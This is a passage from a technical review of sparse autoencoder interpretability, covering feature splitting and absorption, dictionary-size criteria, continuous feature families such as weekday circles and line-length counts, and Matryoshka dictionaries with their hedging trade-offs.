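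*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the proof compares only one series of possible dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best dictionary overall absorbs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result by deriving a condition that every locally optimal dictionary must meet. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the pair fails this condition unless their vectors are identical. The dictionary can become stable through splitting, which replaces "dog" with a feature for each breed, or through absorption, which keeps "labrador" and narrows "dog" to all other dogs. The same condition therefore explains both effects, though the analysis covers an ideal dictionary without the limits of a real encoder.

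### The model, the data or the objective

A missing broad feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the broad concept, since the training objective would remove the feature even if the model had the concept. Dorrell also gives a reason to doubt that an unlimited dictionary would return a model's true features. Whenever two features are active on an input, a single feature pointing directly at that input would have a lower penalty. With enough features, the best dictionary would have one for each direction in which training inputs lie from a central point, which in the extreme case means one feature per input.

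A lower training loss doesn't show that a larger dictionary has found better features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simple case in which 1,000 randomly constructed features have a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two features.

Splitting stops under some conditions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used small networks trained on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, and varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. The feature count levelled off with a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1 but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. Dorrell's theory suggests this happens because an extra feature can lower the loss only while the reconstruction error on some input exceeds the strength of the penalty. The plateau therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. In a language model, where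 nobody knows the true number of features, a plateau alone would be weak evidence of having found it.

Whether one feature counts as the parent of another can also depend on the text a researcher uses, even when the model is the same. Dorrell tested about 3,700 features from a GPT-2 Small dictionary and found no pair that violated the condition on the web text used to train the dictionary. On French and German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs did violate it, usually a parent and a child. For example, one feature responds to French loan words, which are rare in English. In French text it is active so widely that a grammatical feature never fires without it.

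A split most clearly reflects the model itself when the resulting features have different effects, as the two versions of "the" do. Such differences are a better reason to keep features apart than their separation in a larger dictionary. Curved arrangements of activations further complicate splitting, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how they affect large dictionaries.

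### Regrouping split features

Researchers can merge narrow features after training, and decoder similarity is the simplest way to choose which ones to merge. The similarity threshold depends on the model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

Grouping by decoder similarity can also merge too many features. In the example of colours and shapes, if the six basic vectors are at right angles, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just above the threshold for GPT-2. Every combination links a colour to a shape, so all 15 features from the two dictionaries end up in one connected group. A researcher would notice a very large group with no common theme.

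With absorption, the same measure merges too few features. The "short" feature points so weakly in the S direction that any threshold low enough to include it would also include many unrelated features. Researchers can detect such omissions by looking for words that a probe classifies correctly but that activate no feature in the group.

Bricken and colleagues compared activations instead. For each pair of features, they calculated the cosine similarity of the activations over the tokens where the first is active, then over the tokens where the second is active, and kept the higher value. They linked the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4. For example, a broad feature might be active on 100 tokens and a narrow one on 10 of those, both always with a strength of 1. Their similarity is 10/√(100 × 10), or 0.32, over the 100 tokens and 1 over the 10 tokens, so the method links them.

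Matching features by how much their activations overlap works well between dictionaries of different sizes but can fail within one. If one base64 feature is active only on letters and another only on digits, their similarity is zero. A broad feature from a smaller dictionary can connect them because it overlaps with both. But Bricken and colleagues found that features both split and merge from one size to the next, so the links don't form a tree. A narrow feature may have two parents, and the researcher then has to choose one or allow groups to overlap. A feature that is active almost everywhere will appear to be related to nearly every other feature.

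### Choosing a size by description length

Researchers can also try to avoid excessive splitting by choosing a better size at the start. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits at a fixed level of accuracy. If L₀ features are active on an input, out of D in the dictionary, and each activation takes B bits, the description needs at most about

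L₀ (B + log₂ D)

The second term is the number of bits needed to identify the active features, and it grows with the dictionary. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 active at a time and 7 bits for each active feature's value, the two terms total 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits. They seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them, because their formula gives about 2,006. The intermediate dictionary needs the fewest bits either way, although the comparison favors it because it reproduces the activations slightly inaccurately.

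On images of handwritten digits, the criterion selected features that look like pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had small fragments, and wider ones had features close to whole digits from the training set.

Description length can also determine whether a split is worthwhile. Suppose concepts A and B each appear in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have two features, one for each concept, or three features, for A alone, B alone, and both together. The table applies the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues to invented frequencies and counts only the bits needed to state which features are active.

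| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | Three | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (closely linked) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs (closely linked) | Three | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Sparsity favours three features in both cases, but description length favours them only when A and B usually occur together.

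However, the criterion doesn't prevent absorption. Suppose a parent is present on 10% of inputs and its child on 2%, always with the parent. Encoding them as separate features takes 0.610 bits, but only 0.544 if the child has absorbed its parent's direction. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that includes the child only when the parent is active. This takes 0.541 bits, only slightly less than absorption here, and ordinary dictionaries don't link features this way. Other researchers have tried to solve the problem during training, for example with Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow features together.

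The method also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train and compare many dictionaries. The share of dead features, which are never active, is an easier-to-measure sign that a dictionary is too large. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the activations in a medical imaging model. It used 16 because the smallest had broad, mixed features and the largest had many dead ones. But a dictionary with many dead features can still be missing concepts. About 65% of the features in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead, and it still lacked features for many London boroughs.

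Oversized dictionaries may also make single features look unimportant. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested whether each feature's decoder vector, taken separately, plays a role in the model's attention. A smaller share of features passed in Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary of 32,768 features, than in Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384. One proposed explanation is that each split feature carries only part of a concept's effect. The models differ in other ways, so a better test would compare two dictionary sizes for the same model and check whether merging the split features restores the effect.

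## Families of features that cover one continuous quantity

Some groups of features divide up a single quantity, such as a date or a length, with each feature covering one range of values, like a bin in a histogram. The model may represent the quantity itself, while the number of features and the boundaries between them depend on the dictionary, in which case the group is more basic than its members.

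### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. A dictionary has seven features, one per day, and each feature's decoder vector points to its day. The vectors of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and the vectors of days three apart have a similarity of −0.90.

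If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, no single direction captures the day of the week. Monday scores 1 along its own vector, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. Turning the direction 10 degrees towards Tuesday gives every day a different score, but the scores put the days in the wrong order: Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, from highest to lowest. The steps are also uneven, since moving on one day lowers the score by 0.24 from Monday but raises it by 0.87 from Saturday. In two dimensions, moving on one day is always the same rotation.

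A dictionary could cover this plane with four features, one for each direction along two axes. Most days would then activate two of them, and the activations would total 1.27 on average. With one feature per day, the total is always 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with seven features, although the model uses only two dimensions.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such cases. They call a multidimensional representation irreducible if no rotation separates it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

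Engels and colleagues sorted the features of GPT-2 dictionaries into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder vectors. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from its features alone, plotted the results on several planes, and scored each plot in two ways. The first score measures how strongly the two axes depend on each other at the rotation where they depend least. The second measures how many points fit into one narrow band, since a large number is a sign of separate parts. When the two scores were combined, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in the right order. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these clusters by eye, however. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined, and another method put months 105th.

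A high rank doesn't show that the quantity is continuous. Seven isolated points spaced evenly around a circle would also score well, because a narrow band across the circle covers at most two of them.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then moved the representation of the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In one layer of Mistral, intervening on a circle fitted directly to the activations put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits on average. Using a circle in the plane from the dictionary cluster gave a lead of 2.01, so that plane was nearly the right one.

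These experiments show that the circle encodes the day named in the prompt, but not that the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has these circles, yet it answers only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, which solves such problems by ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues could read the answer at the final token after layer 18, but they found no reliable circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

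### Counting characters

Character counts are closer to a continuous quantity. Many documents have lines of fixed width, so a language model has to predict where each line ends, although its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the line width is about 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its full stop and a space, so the model predicts a line break.

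Ten dictionary features respond to the position in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and features for later positions cover wider ranges. Two features are active in most positions, and their relative strengths indicate where the position falls between them. The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A reconstruction from the ten features follows this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's vector.

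Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one direction isn't enough to represent the count, even though a linear formula can predict it from the activations with an R² of 0.985. First, in one dimension, 150 counts would have to lie very close together or stretch over a huge range. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line's width, and an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. With one dimension each, a count of 60 on a 60-character line and a count of 40 on a 90-character line would both give 3,600, though only the first line is full. When the count and the width each lie on a curve, the head can rotate one curve to line up with the other, so that the product peaks just before the line is full.

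Removing the subspace that contains the curve seriously hurt the model's performance only where a line break was due. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, only within this six-dimensional subspace, changed whether the model predicted a break. Both experiments acted on the whole subspace, so they support treating the count as a unit but don't support dividing it into ten features in particular.

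Feature descriptions would have been a poor guide to this family. Before testing the features on text with controlled line widths, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, with no obvious differences between them. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports failures of automatic descriptions for position features in open models.

### How dictionaries divide a curve

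*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a dictionary of features can represent a manifold, meaning a curve or curved surface of activations. The dictionary captures the manifold if a small, fixed set of features can rebuild every point. It shatters the manifold if each feature covers its own stretch and few overlap. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many redundant features overlap and no small set can rebuild every point.

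Five kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B showed mostly dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction long after they outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some covered a decade and others responded to a particular last digit, so they were active once every ten years. An analyst can't arrange all of these in one sequence.

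Finding the members of a family is also difficult. Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder similarity is unreliable, because features covering the same manifold can point in unrelated directions. Decoder similarity works in the weekday example only because there are enough features. Each day's feature has a similarity of 0.62 with the next, so a threshold of 0.5 links all seven in a chain, even though Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions. Four features, each at right angles to the next, would have no links.

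Their alternative groups features by their activations. They fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, with a base rate for each feature and a coupling for each pair. After allowing for all the other features, the coupling is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Features with strong couplings of either sign go in the same group. On nine features for colours, days and temperatures, this separated the three quantities much better than decoder similarity did. However, nine features are a small test, and a strong coupling alone doesn't indicate a continuous quantity, because features for dog breeds would also exclude one another.

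Dividing a common curve ever more finely might also use up features that a dictionary needs for rarer concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n features reduce the loss on any one concept in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that a dictionary of size N finds grows as

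N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation with one curve and many ordinary concepts, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

This may not happen in practice. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points also varied in strength, as real activations do, adding features stopped helping at about two per dimension. They also found few nearly parallel features among those in use in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, but they leave the question open.

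### Dictionaries made of blocks

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) avoid dividing the curve by building the dictionary from blocks of directions instead of single directions. Training limits how many blocks are active, but an active block can combine its directions in any amounts, including negative ones. The length of the resulting vector measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block gives the value. One two-dimensional block could replace all seven weekday features.

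On artificial data made by adding known lines, curves and surfaces, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each part's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data matched the assumptions behind the blocks, so the result shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

For real activations, Fel and colleagues compared description lengths, the criterion that Ayonrinde and colleagues had proposed for choosing a dictionary's size. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Specifying 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. On the image model DINOv3, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Even when each block had 16 dimensions available, the average block used about three.

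They also revisited a well-known family of neurons in InceptionV1, an older image model, that detect curved lines at different orientations. Each neuron covers a range of angles, with gaps between the ranges. Features from a sparse autoencoder fill most of the gaps, but each feature still covers only part of the circle. A single block covered every orientation. About 18% of the block's variation repeats every 180 degrees, which probably explains why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

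This is good evidence that the neurons share one representation, but a compact description of activations doesn't show that later layers use the block as a unit. The researcher also sets the maximum block size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the separate features are basic. It takes twelve features for months from a dictionary of about 131,000 and plots their activation strengths without using their directions. The months' curved shape still appears, so correlated activations are enough to produce it. Both views predict this result, though, because features that tile a real curve would overlap with their neighbours and so also have correlated activations.

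### Telling a continuous family from a loose cluster

A researcher can check whether the members of a group have a natural order, whether their activations overlap smoothly, and whether moving an activation along the curve has gradual effects. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made similar checks on the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

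To check whether the features follow the order of the quantity, the researcher arranges them by their decoder vectors or activations before comparing their order with the quantity. Sorting them by the value at which each is most active would make almost any collection look orderly. Seven points on a circle, one for each day of the week, can have 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and direction, so a match with the calendar is unlikely to be chance.

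The match may still reflect the training text rather than a quantity the model uses. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that months form a circle in simple word-embedding models if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that cyclical structures also arise when small networks compress correlated words.

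A researcher can check the overlap by changing the quantity in small steps, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and recording each feature's activation. In a continuous family, one feature fades as the next becomes stronger. Averages over many prompts can show this pattern even when the features don't overlap. If half the prompts with 50 characters activate only one feature and the other half activate only the next, both features average half strength. A dictionary can also hide a smooth transition in the model by splitting a curve into many separate features.

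Context can also make the structure harder to see. In web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, enough to fill the gaps between days. They then put each of the seven days after the same preceding text and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and seven distinct clusters appeared, because the context had mostly shifted all the days together.

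The gaps between neighbouring days could still represent the times between them. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not along it.

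Interventions test whether positions between the members have meaning in the model. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports smooth changes in behaviour along a fitted weekday curve. Gupta and colleagues also found a fairly smooth response when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where changes in the activation pass almost directly into the logits. When they steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. An intervention close to the output can therefore make separate states look continuous.

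They also steered halfway towards a neighbouring day on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which moved the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, associated with early and late times, moved it by between one and two hours. The weekday features therefore share a plane and an order, but describing them with seven separate labels loses little information, because the positions between the days don't seem to encode the time.

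Abrupt responses can also mislead when the possible outputs are discrete. Weekday names are separate tokens, and removing their logits weakened the step pattern but didn't eliminate it. With character counts, the model must either break the line or continue it, so even a continuous count could produce a sudden change near the limit. The model's internal estimate of the characters remaining is a better measure there, because it can change gradually before the decision does.

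## Matryoshka dictionaries: training broad and narrow features together

Some families of features have a broad member and several narrower ones, such as a feature for female words and separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue". Ordinary training tends to damage the broad feature through absorption, in which the broad feature stops firing wherever a narrower one has taken its place. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective to prevent this. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each dictionary contains several smaller ones, each of which has to reconstruct the model's activations on its own.

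### The nested objective

A Matryoshka dictionary is a sparse autoencoder whose features have a fixed numbering. The researcher chooses several sizes m, and for each size the first m features, called a prefix, have to rebuild the activation **x** without help from the rest. The loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes:

L(**x**) = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖² + αL_aux

**x̂**ₘ = **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + … + fₘ(**x**)**d**ₘ

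The term L_aux revives dead features by training them on the error that the active ones leave.

In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the one that uses every feature. Training therefore tends to fill the early positions with features that reduce the error on many inputs.

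A rule called BatchTopK keeps the dictionary sparse, in place of a penalty on activation strength. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the B × K largest activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. If K is 40, an average of 40 features are active per token, but the number varies from token to token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

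This selection happens once for the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses whichever of its own features are selected. In a separate dictionary of 36,864 features, an average of 32 were active per token, and 22 of those (69%) were among the first 2,304 features, which make up about 6% of the dictionary.

### Why a silent parent is costly

The input is again **p** + **c**, where the parent direction **p** and the child direction **c** are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent feature is in the first prefix, and the child feature is only in the full dictionary.

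| | Active features | Error, full dictionary | Error, first prefix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child both active | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent silent, child has absorbed it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary dictionary is trained on only one reconstruction error, that of the full dictionary, which is zero with or without absorption, so sparsity favours absorption. In the Matryoshka dictionary, the first prefix can't use the child feature. Its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2 if the parent is inactive, but only 1 if the parent is active, because then only the child's part is missing. With five prefixes and the child in the last block, absorption would add 1 to the error of each of the four smaller prefixes.

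Absorption can still be advantageous under BatchTopK, because when the parent is inactive, another feature can be active in its place, which might reduce the total error by more than absorption increases it. The objective also doesn't discourage absorption when parent and child are in the same block, because every prefix then contains both or neither, and absorption does not increase the error in any of them.

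### Three experiments

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each its own direction, and let a child appear only with its parent. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with 20 features learned parent features that stopped activating whenever a child was present. A Matryoshka version of the same size, with prefix lengths drawn at random during training, kept the parents active and learned directions close to the true ones.

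The second experiment used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had narrow features for both names and a broad feature that still fired on them. The researchers picked this example to illustrate absorption, so it doesn't indicate how often the method succeeds.

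In their main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens of text and compared them with six other kinds of sparse autoencoder. They measured absorption with the first-letter test from *A is for Absorption*. The table compares Matryoshka with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary at an average of 40 active features.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
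|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries also did better than BatchTopK on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a profession or a programming language from a single feature. Their features had less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues tested this by trying to decompose the decoder vectors with a meta-SAE, the second autoencoder that Leask and colleagues had used. It explained 42% of the variance for Matryoshka and 55% for BatchTopK.

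The effect on absorption is large, and the parent concepts came from probes on the model's activations, not from the dictionary being tested. But the test covers only first letters. On models trained on board games, where the true features are known, Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than the others, and did somewhat worse when more than about 150 features were active.

Some of the other benchmark results are now weaker evidence for Matryoshka. It had its clearest lead on two tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both tests unreliable and recommended dropping them. On artificial data, one test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. At its usual setting, the other test's scores had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true features. Chanin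 did not audit the absorption measure.

### Worse reconstruction and longer training

Matryoshka dictionaries resist absorption but rebuild activations somewhat less accurately, though this may have little effect on the model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into Gemma, it predicted the next token about as well as with BatchTopK's, provided enough features were active. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

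In return, one training run gives dictionaries of several sizes, because a researcher can use any prefix alone. These are slightly worse than dictionaries trained separately at each size. They explain less variance and do worse on next-token prediction, though the prediction gap shrinks as the prefix grows.

### Hedging in the narrow prefixes

A more serious problem affects the meaning of the early features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated concepts. They call this hedging, because the dictionary reconstructs two concepts imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

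In their simplest case, a dictionary has a single feature, and a child accompanies its parent 20% of the time. If the feature points exactly at the parent, it makes no error when the parent is alone and an error of 1 when the child is there too. The average can be worked out for any other direction, and the best one tilts about 13 degrees towards the child:

| Direction of the feature | Error, parent alone | Error, parent and child | Average |
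|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Tilted 13° towards the child | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The tilted feature's child component is about a quarter the size of its parent component. Chanin and colleagues found the same ratio when they trained a dictionary. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because the child never appears without the parent and so the tilt doesn't make the feature fire more often. If two concepts occur together less often than chance would predict, the feature picks up a negative component of the missing concept.

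To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and an unextended copy. If an old feature had been hedging, its vector should change along the directions of the new ones. In one case, a new feature for style sheets in web pages mostly changed an old feature for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link them. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536.

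The first prefix of a Matryoshka dictionary is a small dictionary of this kind. The method therefore reduces some absorption but introduces hedging. The absorption measure can't detect the hedging, because a parent feature that fires on all the right words passes the test even if its vector points partly in the directions of its child features.

However, the two errors partly cancel out, because absorption makes the parent less active when a child is present and hedging makes it more active. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix's error its own weight. On artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the small prefix produced nearly the right features. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight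 hedging of the most common one.

On Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries with five prefixes and gave each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about 0.32 times the weight of the largest. Compared with equal weights, this reduced splitting and improved classification, and absorption stayed low. Bussmann and colleagues had weighted each prefix by the number of features it adds, and found more absorption than with equal weights. Reducing the weights of smaller prefixes may therefore help only when the reduction is moderate.

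A similar balance explains why most implementations let the errors of large prefixes influence the early features. This influence is the source of the pressure to absorb. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked it, absorption fell in the sparsest dictionaries, but classification and next-token prediction got worse. Chanin and colleagues found strong hedging on artificial data when the influence was blocked.

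### Choosing the prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten prefixes. Using three improved next-token prediction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but prediction was much worse and the features were harder to describe. They chose five as a compromise. Drawing the prefix sizes at random during training gave similar or slightly worse results than fixing them.

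Better evidence for choosing the number of levels is difficult to get. Chanin trained Matryoshka dictionaries with one to four levels, three times each, and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs.

The prefix sizes also determine which features count as broad. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a set of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, has prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. Its first prefix is a sixteenth the size of the one Bussmann and colleagues used, because the aim was to isolate the most frequent features. One of the first 128 responds rather noisily to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. A boundary at 128 keeps later features from absorbing such a feature, but also makes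 hedging more likely.

### An order the model may not have

The training objective produces a sequence from broad to narrow features in any data where some features are more useful than others, so finding that sequence in a finished dictionary is little evidence that the model itself contains it.

A feature's value to a small prefix depends roughly on how often it is active, multiplied by its squared strength, so the sequence isn't strictly ordered by breadth. A feature for one common word, active on 1% of tokens, would come before an equally strong feature for reptiles that is active on 0.01%, even though "reptile" is the broader concept. *SAE++* (2026), which concerns visual concepts, raises a related objection. It defines a mismatch between the directions a prefix spans and the directions of the concepts that level should contain, which can arise because every larger prefix reuses the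 smaller ones. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that features within a block have no order, since swapping two of them leaves the loss unchanged, and proposes a stricter ordering.

Hedging makes the doubt more serious because it can produce a parent feature for concepts that have no common parent. For example, two such concepts, A and B, might have separate directions and each appear in 10% of inputs, with both appearing together in 8%. If the first prefix has room for one feature, pointing it at A leaves an average error of 0.10, while pointing it halfway between A and B leaves 0.02. The full dictionary can then add narrower features for A and B. An analyst would see a broad feature with two children, although the data contain only two concepts that often occur together.

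In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a 50-feature Matryoshka dictionary, with prefixes of 5, 10, 15 and so on, on a recommender system's representations of fashion products. They found that early features matched broad product categories and later ones matched finer categories, and concluded that the representations contain a recoverable hierarchy. The match with real categories is informative because training used no category labels. The broad-to-fine order is much weaker evidence because the training objective favours it.

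*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when it is more efficient to represent a family by its parent direction alone than by its separate children. Its result for Matryoshka training also assumes part of the answer, namely that the smallest prefix learns a feature that points exactly at the parent. The tilt in the hedging example is a reason to expect that the feature often won't point exactly there.

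### What data with known structure can settle

Defenders of the method can reply that it recovers the true features in tests where those features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest such test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, on these activations. Of the known features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent and siblings exclude one another. The other 5,504 have no hierarchy.

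Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations poorly, but their directions came closest to the true ones and their features detected the true features most accurately. Their best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.88 out of 1. Classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.974, so even the best dictionary fell well short of what the activations allow. Matryoshka dictionaries did worse relative to other dictionaries when few features were active, because many of their features had stopped activating altogether.

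*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies a rival method, matching pursuit, to hierarchical features. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. It had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. Good reconstruction is therefore a bad reason to prefer one dictionary over another, and Matryoshka's slightly worse reconstruction on Gemma is a weak argument against it.

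These results rebut the objection that the nested objective distorts a real hierarchy, but they don't show whether it can invent one. The artificial data suit the method unusually well because the 128 tree roots are the most frequent features and the smallest prefix has room for exactly 128. In a language model, broad concepts may be rare, and nobody knows how many there are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried deeper trees and stronger correlations, and Matryoshka generally still did better than the alternatives, but these data also contained a hierarchy. A more direct test would be to train the same dictionary on correlated features with no trees and count the parent features found.

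For a real model, the evidence is better when researchers identify the parent category independently, as they did with probes for first letters. A Matryoshka feature that fires on the whole category then matches information the model has. Without independent evidence, a broad feature in an early block could be a concept in the model or a blend of concepts that occur together.

### Use in released dictionaries

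The method has nevertheless become part of standard practice. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team used a version of the Matryoshka loss because it reduces absorption. These dictionaries control sparsity with a learned threshold for each feature instead of BatchTopK. The team recommends the transcoders for attribution graphs, so researchers who group features in Gemma 3 graphs may now be starting from features shaped by the nested objective.

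*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also used the ordering to save computation when building dictionaries that span several layers. The team started these dictionaries from prefixes of the single-layer ones. Simply joining the prefixes gave many copies of the same concept from different layers, so they worked upwards from the earliest layer and, each time they chose a feature, ruled out its closest matches in later layers. A feature's early position in the ordering is a useful sign that it is worth keeping, whether or not it represents a broad concept.

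McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether Matryoshka training helps resolve feature splitting. Google DeepMind has made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so other groups may have to answer it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes further training to reduce the remaining redundancy.

A Matryoshka dictionary does not record which narrow features belong to which broad one, so an analyst has to work that out afterwards from similarities or shared activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds these links into the dictionary and reports better results than Matryoshka on measures of hierarchy, especially in smaller dictionaries.

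## Learning parent and child links between features

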